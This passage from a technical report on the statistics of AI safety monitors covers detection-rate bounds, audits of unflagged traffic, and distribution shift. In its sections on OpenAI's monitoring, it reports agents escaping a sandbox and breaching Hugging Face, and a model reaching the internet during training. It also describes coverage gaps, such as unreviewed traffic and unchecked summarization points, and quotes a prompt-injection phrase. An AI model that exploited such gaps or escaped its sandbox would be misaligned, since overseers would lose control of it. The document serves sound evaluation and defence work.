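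In the first two settings, the activations clearly helped. At the 5% limit, a text-only monitor detected 37.8% of high-stakes inputs and 61.3% of refusals. The combined monitors still fell short of the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both limits.

The AgentDojo results were much worse. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC in that setting, 0.922, but at the 5% limit it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. At the 10% limit, it flagged four. If the cases are independent, 0 out of 38 gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit.

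A classifier can have a high AUROC and a detection rate near zero because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while the threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those score above nearly all the harmful cases, the threshold must also be above them.

The two figures also count different things. The AUROC of 0.922 compares individual attempts, but each of the 38 cases covers up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao set the threshold using the highest score among each case's safe attempts, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the combined monitor caught 2 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit and the text monitor caught 5.

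The 10% limit on false alarms failed in a different way. The main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%, so Gao concludes that the two sets differed. They shared no user tasks, and all the tasks came from only four suites (groups of tasks that use the same tools). Cases within a suite may also have had similar scores, in which case the 100 calibration cases carried less information than 100 independent ones.

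In the web-agent setting, 23 negative calibration cases were too few to certify either false-alarm limit. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the lowest limit that can be certified is 12.2%, and a 10% limit needs 29 cases. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

Gao does not claim that activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo test covers one small model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The results are still a good reason not to choose a monitor by AUROC alone. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to concentrate on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory because Gao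 had already seen the test data. A similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Related cases counted as independent

Suppose a tester writes 60 attack scenarios and generates ten outputs from each. A monitor that catches one output from a scenario will probably catch most of the other nine, so the 600 results carry less information than 600 independent ones.

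The design effect measures this loss. As Anglin explains, it comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. With m outputs per scenario,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if outputs from the same scenario are no more alike than outputs from different scenarios, and 1 if the monitor always catches either all or none of a scenario's outputs. The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect.

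With ten outputs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 600 outputs provide about as much information as 600/5.5, or about 109, independent cases. If the monitor catches 585 of the 600 outputs, an observed rate of 97.5%, the exact formula gives a lower bound of 96.2% for 600 independent cases but only about 93% for 109. A monitor with a required rate of 95% would therefore pass if the outputs were treated as independent, but fail once the correlation is taken into account.

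Generating more outputs from the same scenarios soon adds little information, and testing new scenarios adds far more. At a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios, 60 scenarios can never provide more information than 60/0.5 = 120 independent cases, however many outputs the tester generates.

The effective sample size is an estimate, and it is less reliable when there are few scenarios. Anglin therefore also multiplies it by (z/t)², where t is the value corresponding to z in Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of scenarios minus one. For a one-sided 95% bound with 60 scenarios, this lowers the effective sample size from 109 to about 106. With ten scenarios, it would lower it by about a fifth.

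If the monitor misses nothing, the results don't vary, so the tester can't use them to estimate the correlation between outputs from the same scenario. The safe course is to pick one output at random from each scenario before the test and count only those. With 600 outputs from 60 scenarios, a monitor that catches all 60 of the chosen outputs has a lower bound of 95.1%. Treating all 600 outputs as independent would give 99.5%.

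### Resampling by whole scenario

Resampling can account for related cases without an explicit estimate of the correlation. In the cluster bootstrap, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw 60 scenarios at random from the original 60, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the outputs of each scenario drawn, and calculate the detection rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
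4. Take the value that 5% of the calculated rates fall below as the lower bound.

A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the outputs within each scenario. Both versions share the ordinary bootstrap's weakness when the detection rate is near 100%. Anglin's remedy is similar too, except that it adds the artificial hit and miss as one extra scenario.

Anglin compared the methods on simulated classifiers with an average accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1, with texts grouped by person instead of by scenario. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true rate only 91.7% of the time, even with the artificial case. The hierarchical version's interval contained it 94.7% of the time, as did the Agresti-Coull interval with both corrections to the sample size. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to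 95%, and the hierarchical version was somewhat too cautious. A tester with many outputs from few scenarios should therefore prefer the hierarchical version or the corrected formula.

Treating related test actions as independent can make an interval much too narrow. Beno's 1,108 test actions came from only 44 families of related scenarios, so Beno resampled whole families to compute its intervals. Adding examples to the rules lowered Jev 1.14's interruption rate on harmless actions by 25.8 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 40.8. Treating the 252 harmless actions as independent would have given an interval of roughly 19 to 32 points, less than half as wide.

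The effect was smaller in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, in which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own detector for prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The 5,000 test records included many copies and adaptations of the same texts, and formed only 1,286 groups. Resampling whole groups widened the interval for the detection rate from 94.0–95.5% to 93.7–95.7%.

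The duplicates also unexpectedly showed that CASCADE changed during the test. It blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but sent them to human review instead when they appeared again later, because a component that supplied the blocking threshold had a warm-up period of about 50 requests. Both outcomes counted as detections, so the published rate hardly changed, but if the test had counted only blocked requests, its result would have depended on the order of the cases.

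### One task with many chances to alarm

Related outputs also matter for false alarms. If a monitor checks every step of a harmless task and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the risk accumulates as it does over repeated acceptance tests. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps and 64% over 20.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. Gao notes that without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. The tester therefore can't work out how often the monitor interrupts a task from the false-alarm rate per step alone, however many steps they check.

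Applying several rules to one action has the same effect. With the one-sentence rules, Jev 1.14 had a false-alarm rate of 2.49% per rule, and the 23 rules together interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. If the alarms had been independent, they would have interrupted about 44%. With the longer rules, the rate per rule was 0.83%, and the rules together interrupted only 4.8% of harmless actions, compared with about 17% if the alarms had been independent. The alarms evidently overlapped, and the amount of overlap depended on how the rules were worded.

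If an operator wants to limit interruptions per task, the tester has to calibrate the threshold on whole tasks. The tester records the highest score in each of at least 59 independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold from those scores. This certifies a 5% limit per task without assuming anything about how the steps are related. The limit applies only to tasks of similar length, since a longer task has more chances to trigger an alarm.

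### Wrong labels

A wrong label can move the detection rate in either direction. If a tester labels a harmless output as harmful and the monitor rightly lets it through, the test records a miss. When 2% of the cases labeled harmful are harmless, even a perfect monitor has a 30% chance of completing a 59-case test without a miss.

The opposite error, labeling harmful outputs as harmless, is more dangerous because it can make the detection rate look too high. Suppose a monitor catches 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs, but the labelers fail to recognize 60 subtle ones, of which the monitor catches only ten. The test then includes 940 harmful outputs and 890 hits, so the observed detection rate is 94.7% instead of 90%. This error is most likely when the labels come from a model that misses the same kinds of harmful outputs as the monitor.

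Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took their labels from the original collections without checking them all. They read eight randomly chosen false alarms from CASCADE and found that one was a request for software to take over a vehicle's control system, which CASCADE had correctly flagged but the collection had mislabeled as harmless. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but finding one in so small a sample suggests there are more.

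In Beno's test, one language model, GPT-6, wrote the cases and their labels, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the cases again without seeing GPT-6's labels. They agreed on 99.9% of labels, but two models can make the same mistake. Before the test, people reviewed only the cases used for development. The labels followed a detailed rulebook, while the shortest version of the rules gave the monitors only one sentence each, so some of the recorded misses may be reasonable readings of a vague rule.

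Checking the labels after the test can bias the result. If a tester reviews only the misses and discards those with wrong labels, the detection rate can only rise. A fair review also includes hits, and the reviewers should not know which cases the monitor caught. The tester can also calculate the bound twice, once with the original labels and once with every disputed case counted against the monitor. If the monitor passes both times, the disputed labels don't affect the decision.

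### Harmful examples found by a similar classifier

A test set drawn only from outputs that an existing classifier has flagged leaves out every harmful output that classifier missed. Testers may build the set this way because harmful outputs are rare.

Suppose real traffic contains 1,000 harmful outputs and an old monitor flags 800 of them. A new monitor, trained on similar data, catches 780 of those 800 but only 60 of the other 200, so its true detection rate is 84%. A test that uses only the 800 flagged outputs gives an observed rate of 97.5% and a lower bound of 96.4%. Collecting more examples in the same way would bring the bound closer to 97.5% and further from the true rate.

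Evaluators can fix this by finding test cases without relying on a monitor similar to the one being tested. They can use incident reports, attacks by human testers, or a random sample of unflagged outputs that people read. Anthropic's 52 real Claude Code actions, for example, came from people's refusals and reports.

Test cases can also be too similar to the examples a detector uses. CASCADE compares each text with a fixed reference set of 561 distinct examples, 412 of which also appeared word for word in the test corpus. Among malicious texts that the researchers had not adapted, CASCADE detected 92.4% of the 303 that were in the reference set and 83.2% of the 642 that were not.

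A simpler check would have missed this difference. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed all the shared records, the overall detection rate rose only from 94.8% to 94.9%. Most of the shared records were of the type that was hardest for CASCADE, so removing them also made the test easier. Comparing shared and unshared records of the same type avoids this problem, though other differences between the two groups may explain part of the nine-point gap.

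### Synthetic examples that are easier to catch

CASCADE's detection rate also depended heavily on how the researchers made the test cases. Most of the 3,479 malicious records in its test corpus were adapted from other texts.

| Origin of the malicious record | Records | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 86.2% |
| Transformed | 1,708 | 97.0% |
| Labelled synthetic | 830 | 99.9% |
| All malicious records, including small groups | 3,479 | 94.8% |

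If the records were independent, the overall result would support a lower bound of 94.1%. The original records alone would support only 84.1%. Neither calculation contains a mistake, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from which records the tester counts.

Almost all of the "synthetic" records were existing texts placed inside a fixed template that imitated a message from a system or tool. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could therefore compare 2,493 templated malicious records with the same texts without the template. CASCADE detected 86.0% of the texts on their own and 98.0% inside a template. The malicious templates made the attacks easier to recognize because they added signs of attack, such as "ignore original policy".

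Harmless texts had a different template, which had the opposite effect, lowering the false-alarm rate from 21.2% for the texts alone to 3.2% for the same texts in the template. A rule that looked only for the four malicious templates would have caught 72.8% of all malicious records with no false alarms. A separate detector with 93 hand-written patterns caught 61.1%.

With templates and duplicates removed, CASCADE's detection rate was 85.8% and its false-alarm rate was 21.1%. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers developed the detector and its thresholds on the same corpus they used to test it. A referral to a human reviewer also counts as a flag in these figures. Over the full corpus, the version tested referred 68.5% of requests and blocked about 1%, so its high detection rate depended on people reading most of the requests.

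Anthropic's Claude Code monitor also detected a larger share of the synthetic cases than of the real ones, but the two sets involved different kinds of harm.

Synthetic cases can also leave out whole types of input. Beno wanted 55% of the test actions to be shorter than one kilobyte, based on records of real agent sessions, but 75% were. To test how models would handle very long actions if they received only the beginning, Beno cut 20 actions to their first 16 kilobytes, and the detection rate of ten models fell from 100% to 65.2%. Because the set has so few long actions, such a weakness would hardly change the overall detection rate.

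Developers can still use synthetic cases, which may be the only way to get enough examples of a rare harm. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend using neutral templates for both harmful and harmless texts, recording which text each case came from, and reporting results separately for each origin. They also suggest testing a simple rule that uses only the template. If that rule does well, the test can't show whether a monitor detects harm or has only learned to recognize the template.

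## Can the detection rate be bounded on live traffic?

An operator can bound the detection rate on live traffic, but only if people also read outputs that the monitor did not flag, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are harmful. Live traffic has no artificial templates that make harm easier to spot, and its harmful outputs are the ones the monitor has to catch.

Suppose a monitor screens 101,000 outputs in a month and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read every flagged output and confirm that 400 are harmful. The monitor's precision is 40%, but its detection rate could be almost anything. It caught 99% of the harmful outputs if the 100,000 unflagged outputs include 4 harmful ones, but only 9% if they include 4,000. The reviewers would see the same 400 hits and 600 false alarms in both cases.

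### A random audit of unflagged outputs

The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unflagged outputs and have people read those too. The operator knows what share of the outputs the auditors read, so each harmful output they find stands for a known number of misses:

estimated misses = harmful outputs found / share audited

estimated detection rate = confirmed hits / (confirmed hits + estimated misses)

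In the example, auditors read 5% of the unflagged outputs, or 5,000, and find 2 harmful ones. Each represents 20 harmful outputs, so the monitor missed an estimated 40. It caught 400, or about 91% of the estimated total of 440.

An estimate from two finds is very uncertain. To get a lower bound, the operator asks how many misses there could be if the auditors found only two. With 126 misses, the auditors would find 6.3 on average, and two or fewer only about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 126 misses, and the lower bound on the detection rate is 400/(400 + 126), or about 76%.

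The figure of 6.3 comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The figure is 3.0 for no finds and 4.7 for one. Dividing the figure by the share audited gives the upper limit on misses. An exact calculation gives a limit of 123 misses instead of 126, so the Poisson shortcut is slightly cautious.

If the auditors find no harmful outputs, the upper limit on the number of misses is still about 60, and the lower bound on the detection rate is about 87%. A 5% audit can easily overlook a few dozen harmful outputs. If there were 40, the auditors would have a 13% chance of finding none.

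The calculation treats several things as known:

- All 400 hits are real, and the reviewers overlooked no harmful output among the flagged ones.
- The auditors recognize every harmful output they read and never mistake a harmless one for harmful.
- Every unflagged output had the same chance of entering the sample, which requires a complete record of the traffic.

The 76% bound does not require the harmful outputs to be independent, because it applies to the share that the monitor caught in that particular month, and the only randomness is in the auditors' draw. A hundred copies of the same attack would count as a hundred harmful outputs, but the bound would still be valid. Independence matters if the operator wants a bound on the monitor's long-run detection rate. Allowing for chance variation in the number of hits lowers the bound by only about 0.1 percentage points if harmful outputs arise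 independently, but could lower it much more if most of them come from a few users.

### How many outputs the auditors have to read

The table shows what larger audits of the same month would support. The last column assumes 40 misses, of which the auditors find exactly the expected number.

| Share audited | Outputs read | Lower bound if auditors find none | Lower bound if they find the expected number |
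|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 87.0% | 76.1% (2 found) |
| 10% | 10,000 | 93.0% | 81.4% (4 found) |
| 20% | 20,000 | 96.4% | 84.7% (8 found) |

With 400 hits, a lower bound of 95% on the detection rate requires auditors to read at least 14.2% of the unflagged outputs and find no harmful ones. If the monitor missed only 8 harmful outputs, and so caught 98%, the auditors would have a 29% chance of finding none of them. A monitor with a true detection rate of 98% has about the same chance of passing a 59-case acceptance test.

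A longer audit period also helps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Over ten similar months, the monitor would have 4,000 hits, and a 5% audit would find about 20 misses. The estimated detection rate would still be 91%, but the lower bound would rise from 76% to 87%. But if the developer changes the monitor during that time, the bound applies to the average detection rate across several versions, and the current version could be worse.

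When harm is rare, auditors have to read many harmless outputs. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful output, auditors must read about 570,000 unflagged outputs, and find no harm, before the lower bound on the detection rate reaches 95%.

### Reading more of the suspicious outputs

Auditors can use their time better by reading a larger share of the outputs that the monitor nearly flagged. In this method, called stratified sampling, the operator divides the unflagged outputs into groups by monitor score, audits a random sample from each group, estimates the misses in each and adds up the estimates.

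Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 unflagged outputs scored just below the alarm threshold, and these contain 32 of the 40 misses, while the other 98,000 contain 8. Auditors who have time to read 5,000 outputs could take 1,000 from the high-scoring group and 4,000 from the rest. Each harmful output found in the high-scoring group would then count as 2 misses, and each one found among the rest would count as 24.5.

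Stratifying the audit reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 28 to about 15. A simple random audit would have to cover about 15,400 outputs to be as precise, so stratifying cuts the auditors' reading by roughly two-thirds.

However, the lower bound may not improve. A typical result would be 16 harmful outputs in the high-scoring sample and none in the other. To get 95% confidence overall, the operator can calculate a 97.5% upper limit for each group. The limits are 46 misses in the high-scoring group and 88 among the rest, which gives a lower bound of 400/534, or 75%, compared with 76% from the simple audit.

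Almost two-thirds of the possible misses are in the group where the auditors found nothing, because 4,000 clean outputs can't rule out dozens of harmful ones among 98,000. The operator still has to audit the low-scoring group to get a valid bound, because a monitor may give an unfamiliar attack a score close to zero, and only an audit of low-scoring outputs would find it.

### An audit that started too late in the process

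An audit can also miss harmful outputs if it samples only what an earlier filter let through. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) gives an example involving security rules instead of harmful outputs. Developers write these rules in CLAUDE.md files, which give instructions to Claude Code. Yan asked how many of the rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a setting that blocks a command.

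The study used two detectors. A keyword search first collected 4,661 candidate passages containing words such as "must" or "never" from 481 files. A language model then judged whether each candidate was a security rule and whether a built-in control matched it.

To check the language model, two security practitioners independently labelled 180 candidates without seeing its answers. The sample had 60 candidates from each of the model's three categories: unrelated to security, security rule without a matching control, and security rule with a matching control. To check the keyword search, one practitioner read 50 complete files without seeing which passages the search had selected.

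| Detector and what it had to find | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: candidates with a matching control | 100% | None given |
| Language model: candidates that are security rules | 67.2% | 52.3–86.7% |
| Keyword search: security rules in complete files | 66.3% | 48.8–82.0% |

The 67.2% comes from a stratified audit. The model had classified 3,791 candidates as unrelated to security, and the practitioners labelled 60 of them, so each labelled candidate represents about 63. The published rates imply that six of the 60 were security rules, which scales up to about 380 misses. A seventh would have lowered the estimated detection rate to about 64%.

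The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks. By the practitioners' final labels, about 50 candidates in total had a matching control that the model had found, and none of the 120 labelled candidates from the other two groups had one. But finding no misses in a sample of 60 out of 3,791 is compatible with up to about 185 misses among the 3,791. If the candidates were independent, the lower bound on the detection rate would be only about 21%. The true rate is probably well above that, because few security rules of any kind had a matching control, but the sample is too small to show it.

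The blind reading of complete files found 95 security rules, but the keyword search had collected only 63 of them. The 32 it missed included statements with no command in them and rules that used words missing from the search list. Labelling more candidates could not have revealed these misses, because the search had already left those rules out of the candidate pool.

Together, the two detectors found only about 45% of the security rules (66.3% of 67.2%). Likewise, if auditors of a two-stage monitor sample only the outputs that the first filter passed to the second stage, they can measure the second stage's detection rate but not the whole system's.

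### When auditors miss harm too

If auditors recognize only some of the harmful outputs they read, the estimated detection rate is too high. Suppose the auditors in the 5% audit recognize only half. The two harmful outputs they found then represent 80 misses instead of 40, so the estimated detection rate falls from 91% to 83% and its lower bound falls from 76% to 61%. Even if they had found none, the lower bound would be 77% instead of 87%.

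False alarms by the auditors have the opposite effect. If they wrongly call one harmless output in 1,000 harmful, an audit of 5,000 outputs will produce about five false finds, which the formula scales up to about 100 false misses. These errors are easy to correct because a second person can check the few outputs the auditors called harmful, whereas finding the harm they overlooked would mean reading all 5,000 again.

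The specialists in Yan's study had written instructions but agreed on only 90% of the candidates when deciding which were security rules. In nearly all the disagreements, the same practitioner counted the candidate as a security rule and the other did not. In a safety audit, choosing one such practitioner over the other could noticeably change the bound.

The operator can measure how much auditors miss by secretly adding known harmful outputs to their workload. If the auditors catch 59 out of 59, their detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The operator can then divide the upper limit on the monitor's misses by this lower limit on the auditors' detection rate, but both limits need 97.5% confidence for the final bound to have 95%. The planted outputs also have to be as hard to recognize as the harmful outputs that got past the monitor. As with mislabelled cases in a prepared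 test, auditors who tend to miss the same outputs as the monitor will make the monitor look better than it is.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI began sending a random sample of unflagged traffic for further review as part of a monitoring system it described in October 2026. The system looks for misaligned behaviour by OpenAI's own agents, such as deception or unauthorized actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the resulting alerts.

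The probes pass anything they flag to the reviewer model, along with a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. According to Diario TI, a technology news site, OpenAI added the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. NDTV Profit reports that reinforcement learning runs for the most capable models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The random sample therefore does not show how well the probes would work on those two workloads.

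The 5% sample is the same size as in the example, but a model reviews it first. The estimate therefore compares the probes with the reviewer's judgments, which can be wrong. Suppose 100 agent actions are harmful, the probes flag 90 of them, and the reviewer recognizes 80% of the harmful actions it sees. The reviewer confirms 72 of the 90. In the random sample, it finds 0.4 of the 10 missed actions on average, which scales up to an estimated 8 misses. The estimated detection rate is 72/80, or 90%, which is correct for the probes. But the two layers together catch only about 72 of the 100, and the sample does not reveal the harmful actions that the reviewer failed to recognize.

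Measuring the whole system would require people, or a clearly better investigator, to check a random sample of what the reviewer cleared. Workloads that skip the probes need the same check, because the reviewer sees all of that traffic but can still miss harm. OpenAI's post has a section on audits of current internal traffic, so the company does more than the 5% sample, but Diario TI reports that the post gives no numerical detection rates. The post does say that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because OpenAI had optimized the monitoring prompt for Sol.

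In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates (miss rates) on open-ended real traffic.

OpenAI's evidence from incidents is encouraging but can't fill this gap. NDTV Profit describes two cases. When OpenAI replayed the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. In September, the system took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during live training. OpenAI knew about the July attack when it strengthened the system, so the replay did not test the system on a new case. Even detecting both of two independent, randomly chosen incidents would support a lower bound of only 22% on the detection rate.

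### Traffic the monitor never sees

A monitor can have a high detection rate and still miss much of the harm if it screens only part of the traffic. The monitored share is the fraction of all traffic that it screens. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an attempt to estimate this share at OpenAI. One researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's code and documents and interviewing its staff. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026.

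Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports a main estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through OpenAI's Responses API was eligible for monitoring. This estimate covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and has substantial uncertainty in both directions. For internal Codex traffic, the eligible share was 99.2%.

Neither figure is a detection rate. To see how the two combine, suppose the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in the traffic it sees. If harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, the share of all harmful actions that it catches is:

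- 0.75 × 0.95 = 71% at the low end of METR's estimate
- 0.94 × 0.95 = 89% at the high end

These are illustrations, not confidence bounds, because the 95% is an assumption and METR's range is a rough estimate.

The assumption that harm is spread evenly may well be wrong. If harmful actions were three times as common in the unmonitored quarter of the traffic, that quarter would contain half of them, and the monitor would catch only 47.5% of all harmful actions. The Hugging Face attack is a real example of harm outside the monitored share. According to Diario TI, it began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active.

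Traffic that is eligible for monitoring can also go unreviewed. Diario TI reports that the researchers also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have escaped review between May and July. The system did not check the points at which an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. If the 10% applies to the eligible 99.2%, the monitor reviewed about 89% of Codex traffic. With a 95% detection rate and evenly spread harm, it would have caught about 85% of harmful actions. In March, SecurityBrief New Zealand had reported OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside monitoring coverage. That figure concerned coding agents, so it does not contradict the 75% to 94% for other traffic. But coverage figures depend heavily on which traffic a company counts and whether "covered" means "reviewed".

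An operator can avoid estimating the monitored share separately by drawing the random audit from all traffic and treating anything the monitor never saw as unflagged. Harm in unmonitored traffic then counts as a miss, and the bound applies to the whole system with no assumption about where the harm is. The sample has to come from a record that does not depend on the monitor, or it will leave out the same traffic the monitor missed.

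OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the monitoring covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The METR exercise did not examine the expanded system, so it can't confirm this.

External traffic is harder to audit. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from customers to its human reviewers. Diario TI says that commitments not to retain some customers' data can limit the context available to the monitor. Without confirmed hits or a random sample that people can read, OpenAI can't use this method to calculate a detection rate for those customers' traffic.

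## Does the bound hold when live outputs differ from the test set?

Operators who can't audit enough live traffic have to rely on a bound from a prepared test. That bound holds for live traffic only if live harmful outputs resemble those in the test. If they don't, the live detection rate can fall below the bound even if the monitor hasn't changed. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

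### How detection falls while the monitor stays the same

Suppose a monitor catches 98% of crude phishing messages and 80% of subtle investment scams. Its overall detection rate depends on how common each type is.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 80% = 94.4% |
| Live traffic | 30% | 70% | 0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 80% = 85.4% |

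If the monitor catches 944 of 1,000 test cases, the lower bound is 93.0%. This bound is valid for the test population, but it is 7.6 percentage points above the detection rate on live traffic. A larger test with the same mixture of cases would widen the gap, because catching 9,440 of 10,000 cases raises the bound to 94.0%.

A changed mixture is the easiest shift to correct for, because the test contains both types and only their proportions are wrong. A new kind of harm is harder to correct for. If the test had contained no investment scams, it would have given no evidence of how many of them the monitor catches.

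A new language can have either effect, and so can a new region with the same language. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) raised the F1 score of Meta's Llama Guard 3 by 0.289 by fine-tuning it on prompts from Taiwan, which included local slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. F1 also counts false alarms, so the gain can't be converted into a detection rate, but it is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Words can change meaning between regions, as with *xífù*, which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. The correct label can change too. Chu and colleagues suggest that the same prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. A tester can check for such differences by including each language in the test set, as Tuzhykov did with Ukrainian and mixed-language messages.

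A new version of the monitored model changes the outputs even if users ask for the same things. In Tuzhykov's audit, detection was far lower for messages from a Qwen model than for those from Claude. A new model also produces different internal activations for the same text, so the developer normally has to retrain any probe and test it again from the beginning.

Harmless outputs change too, and this can push false alarms above their limit, as new tasks did in Gao's AgentDojo test. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) set monitors to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless agent transcripts. They then tested them on transcripts in which the agent goes along with a harmful plan but refuses at the first clearly harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts because of steps before the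 refusal. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false alarms, though some operators might want to know about a user who got that far. If a new version of a model refuses more often, such transcripts could become much more common.

A monitor can also change what the agent outputs. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran an agent on 389 pairs of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, each with and without a monitor that blocked suspicious tool calls. For one monitor, 22 attacks succeeded only when it was on, compared with 29 that succeeded only when it was off. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but Ray found that a blocked agent sometimes takes a different path that leads to another attack. Recordings of unmonitored sessions contain none of the outputs that an agent produces after a block, so a test based on them can't measure detection on those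 outputs.

### Two limits on how far detection can fall

An operator who can limit how much the populations differ can also limit the fall in detection. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular harmful output x in the test population, Q(x) its probability in live traffic, and d(x) the probability that the monitor flags it. Then

D_test − D_live = Σ d(x) · (P(x) − Q(x))

Since d(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the monitor flags every output that is more common in the test and no others. In that case it equals the total variation distance:

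TV = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)), over all x that are more common in the test

The detection rate therefore falls by at most the total variation distance between the two populations of harmful outputs. In the phishing example, if the outputs within each type are the same in both populations, the distance is 0.80 − 0.30, or 50 percentage points, so the live detection rate is at least 44.4%. The actual rate is much higher, at 85.4%. If the operator also knows that detection rates differ by at most 18 points between types, the largest possible fall is 18 × 0.5 = 9 points, which equals the actual fall in this example.

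The basic limit is useful only for very small shifts. To keep a 93.0% bound from falling below 90%, the distance must be at most three points. Using broad categories to measure the distance can also understate it. If phishing stays at 80% of harmful outputs but moves from emails to scripts for phone calls, comparing category shares shows no change.

Another limit uses the largest ratio between the two populations. If no kind of harmful output is more than B times as common in use as in the test, then Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x, and

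live miss rate = Σ (1 − d(x)) · Q(x) ≤ B · Σ (1 − d(x)) · P(x) = B · test miss rate

The miss rate therefore rises at most B-fold. If the test shows a miss rate of at most 5% and B is 3, the live miss rate is at most 15%. The confidence level stays at 95%, provided that B is an upper limit. The live rate reaches 15% only if the test miss rate is 5% and all the misses are in kinds of harm that have become three times as common. Ordinary drift may well leave the rate far below 15%, but an adversary who looks for the monitor's weak spots can push it much closer.

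A developer can prepare for such a shift with a stricter test. When B is 3, guaranteeing a live detection rate of 95% requires a miss rate of at most 1.67% in the test. Showing this takes at least 179 cases with no misses, instead of the 59 needed without a shift.

If the test contained no examples of a new kind of harm, P(x) is zero and no finite B works. The operator can still get a lower bound by assuming the classifier misses all new kinds of harm. If at most 10% of live harm is new and the rest matches the test population, a lower bound of 93.0% on the detection rate falls to 0.90 × 93.0%, or 83.7%.

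### Correcting for a known difference

Reweighting replaces the test set's mix of harm types with the live mix. The tester calculates a detection rate for each type of harm, multiplies it by that type's share of harmful live outputs, and adds up the results. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 85.4%.

The same reweighting works for a lower bound. Suppose the monitor catches 784 of 800 cases of type A and 160 of 200 of type B. The lower bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, are 96.7% for type A and 73.7% for type B. The bound for the live mixture is then 0.30 × 96.7% + 0.70 × 73.7%, or 80.6%, with at least 95% confidence. This is well below the estimate of 85.4% because most live harm is of type B, and the test had only 200 such cases.

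The operator has to know each type's share of live harm, and flagged outputs alone can give the wrong shares. If the monitor caught only 20% of type B instead of 80%, type B would make up only 32% of the harmful outputs it flagged, even though it makes up 70% of live harm. The shares should therefore come from an audit that includes unflagged outputs. Reweighting also assumes that the monitor's detection rate for each type is the same in use as in the test.

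Rejection sampling makes the test set itself resemble live traffic, so that the exact binomial formula applies again:

1. For each type, divide its live share by its test share. This gives 0.375 for type A and 3.5 for type B.
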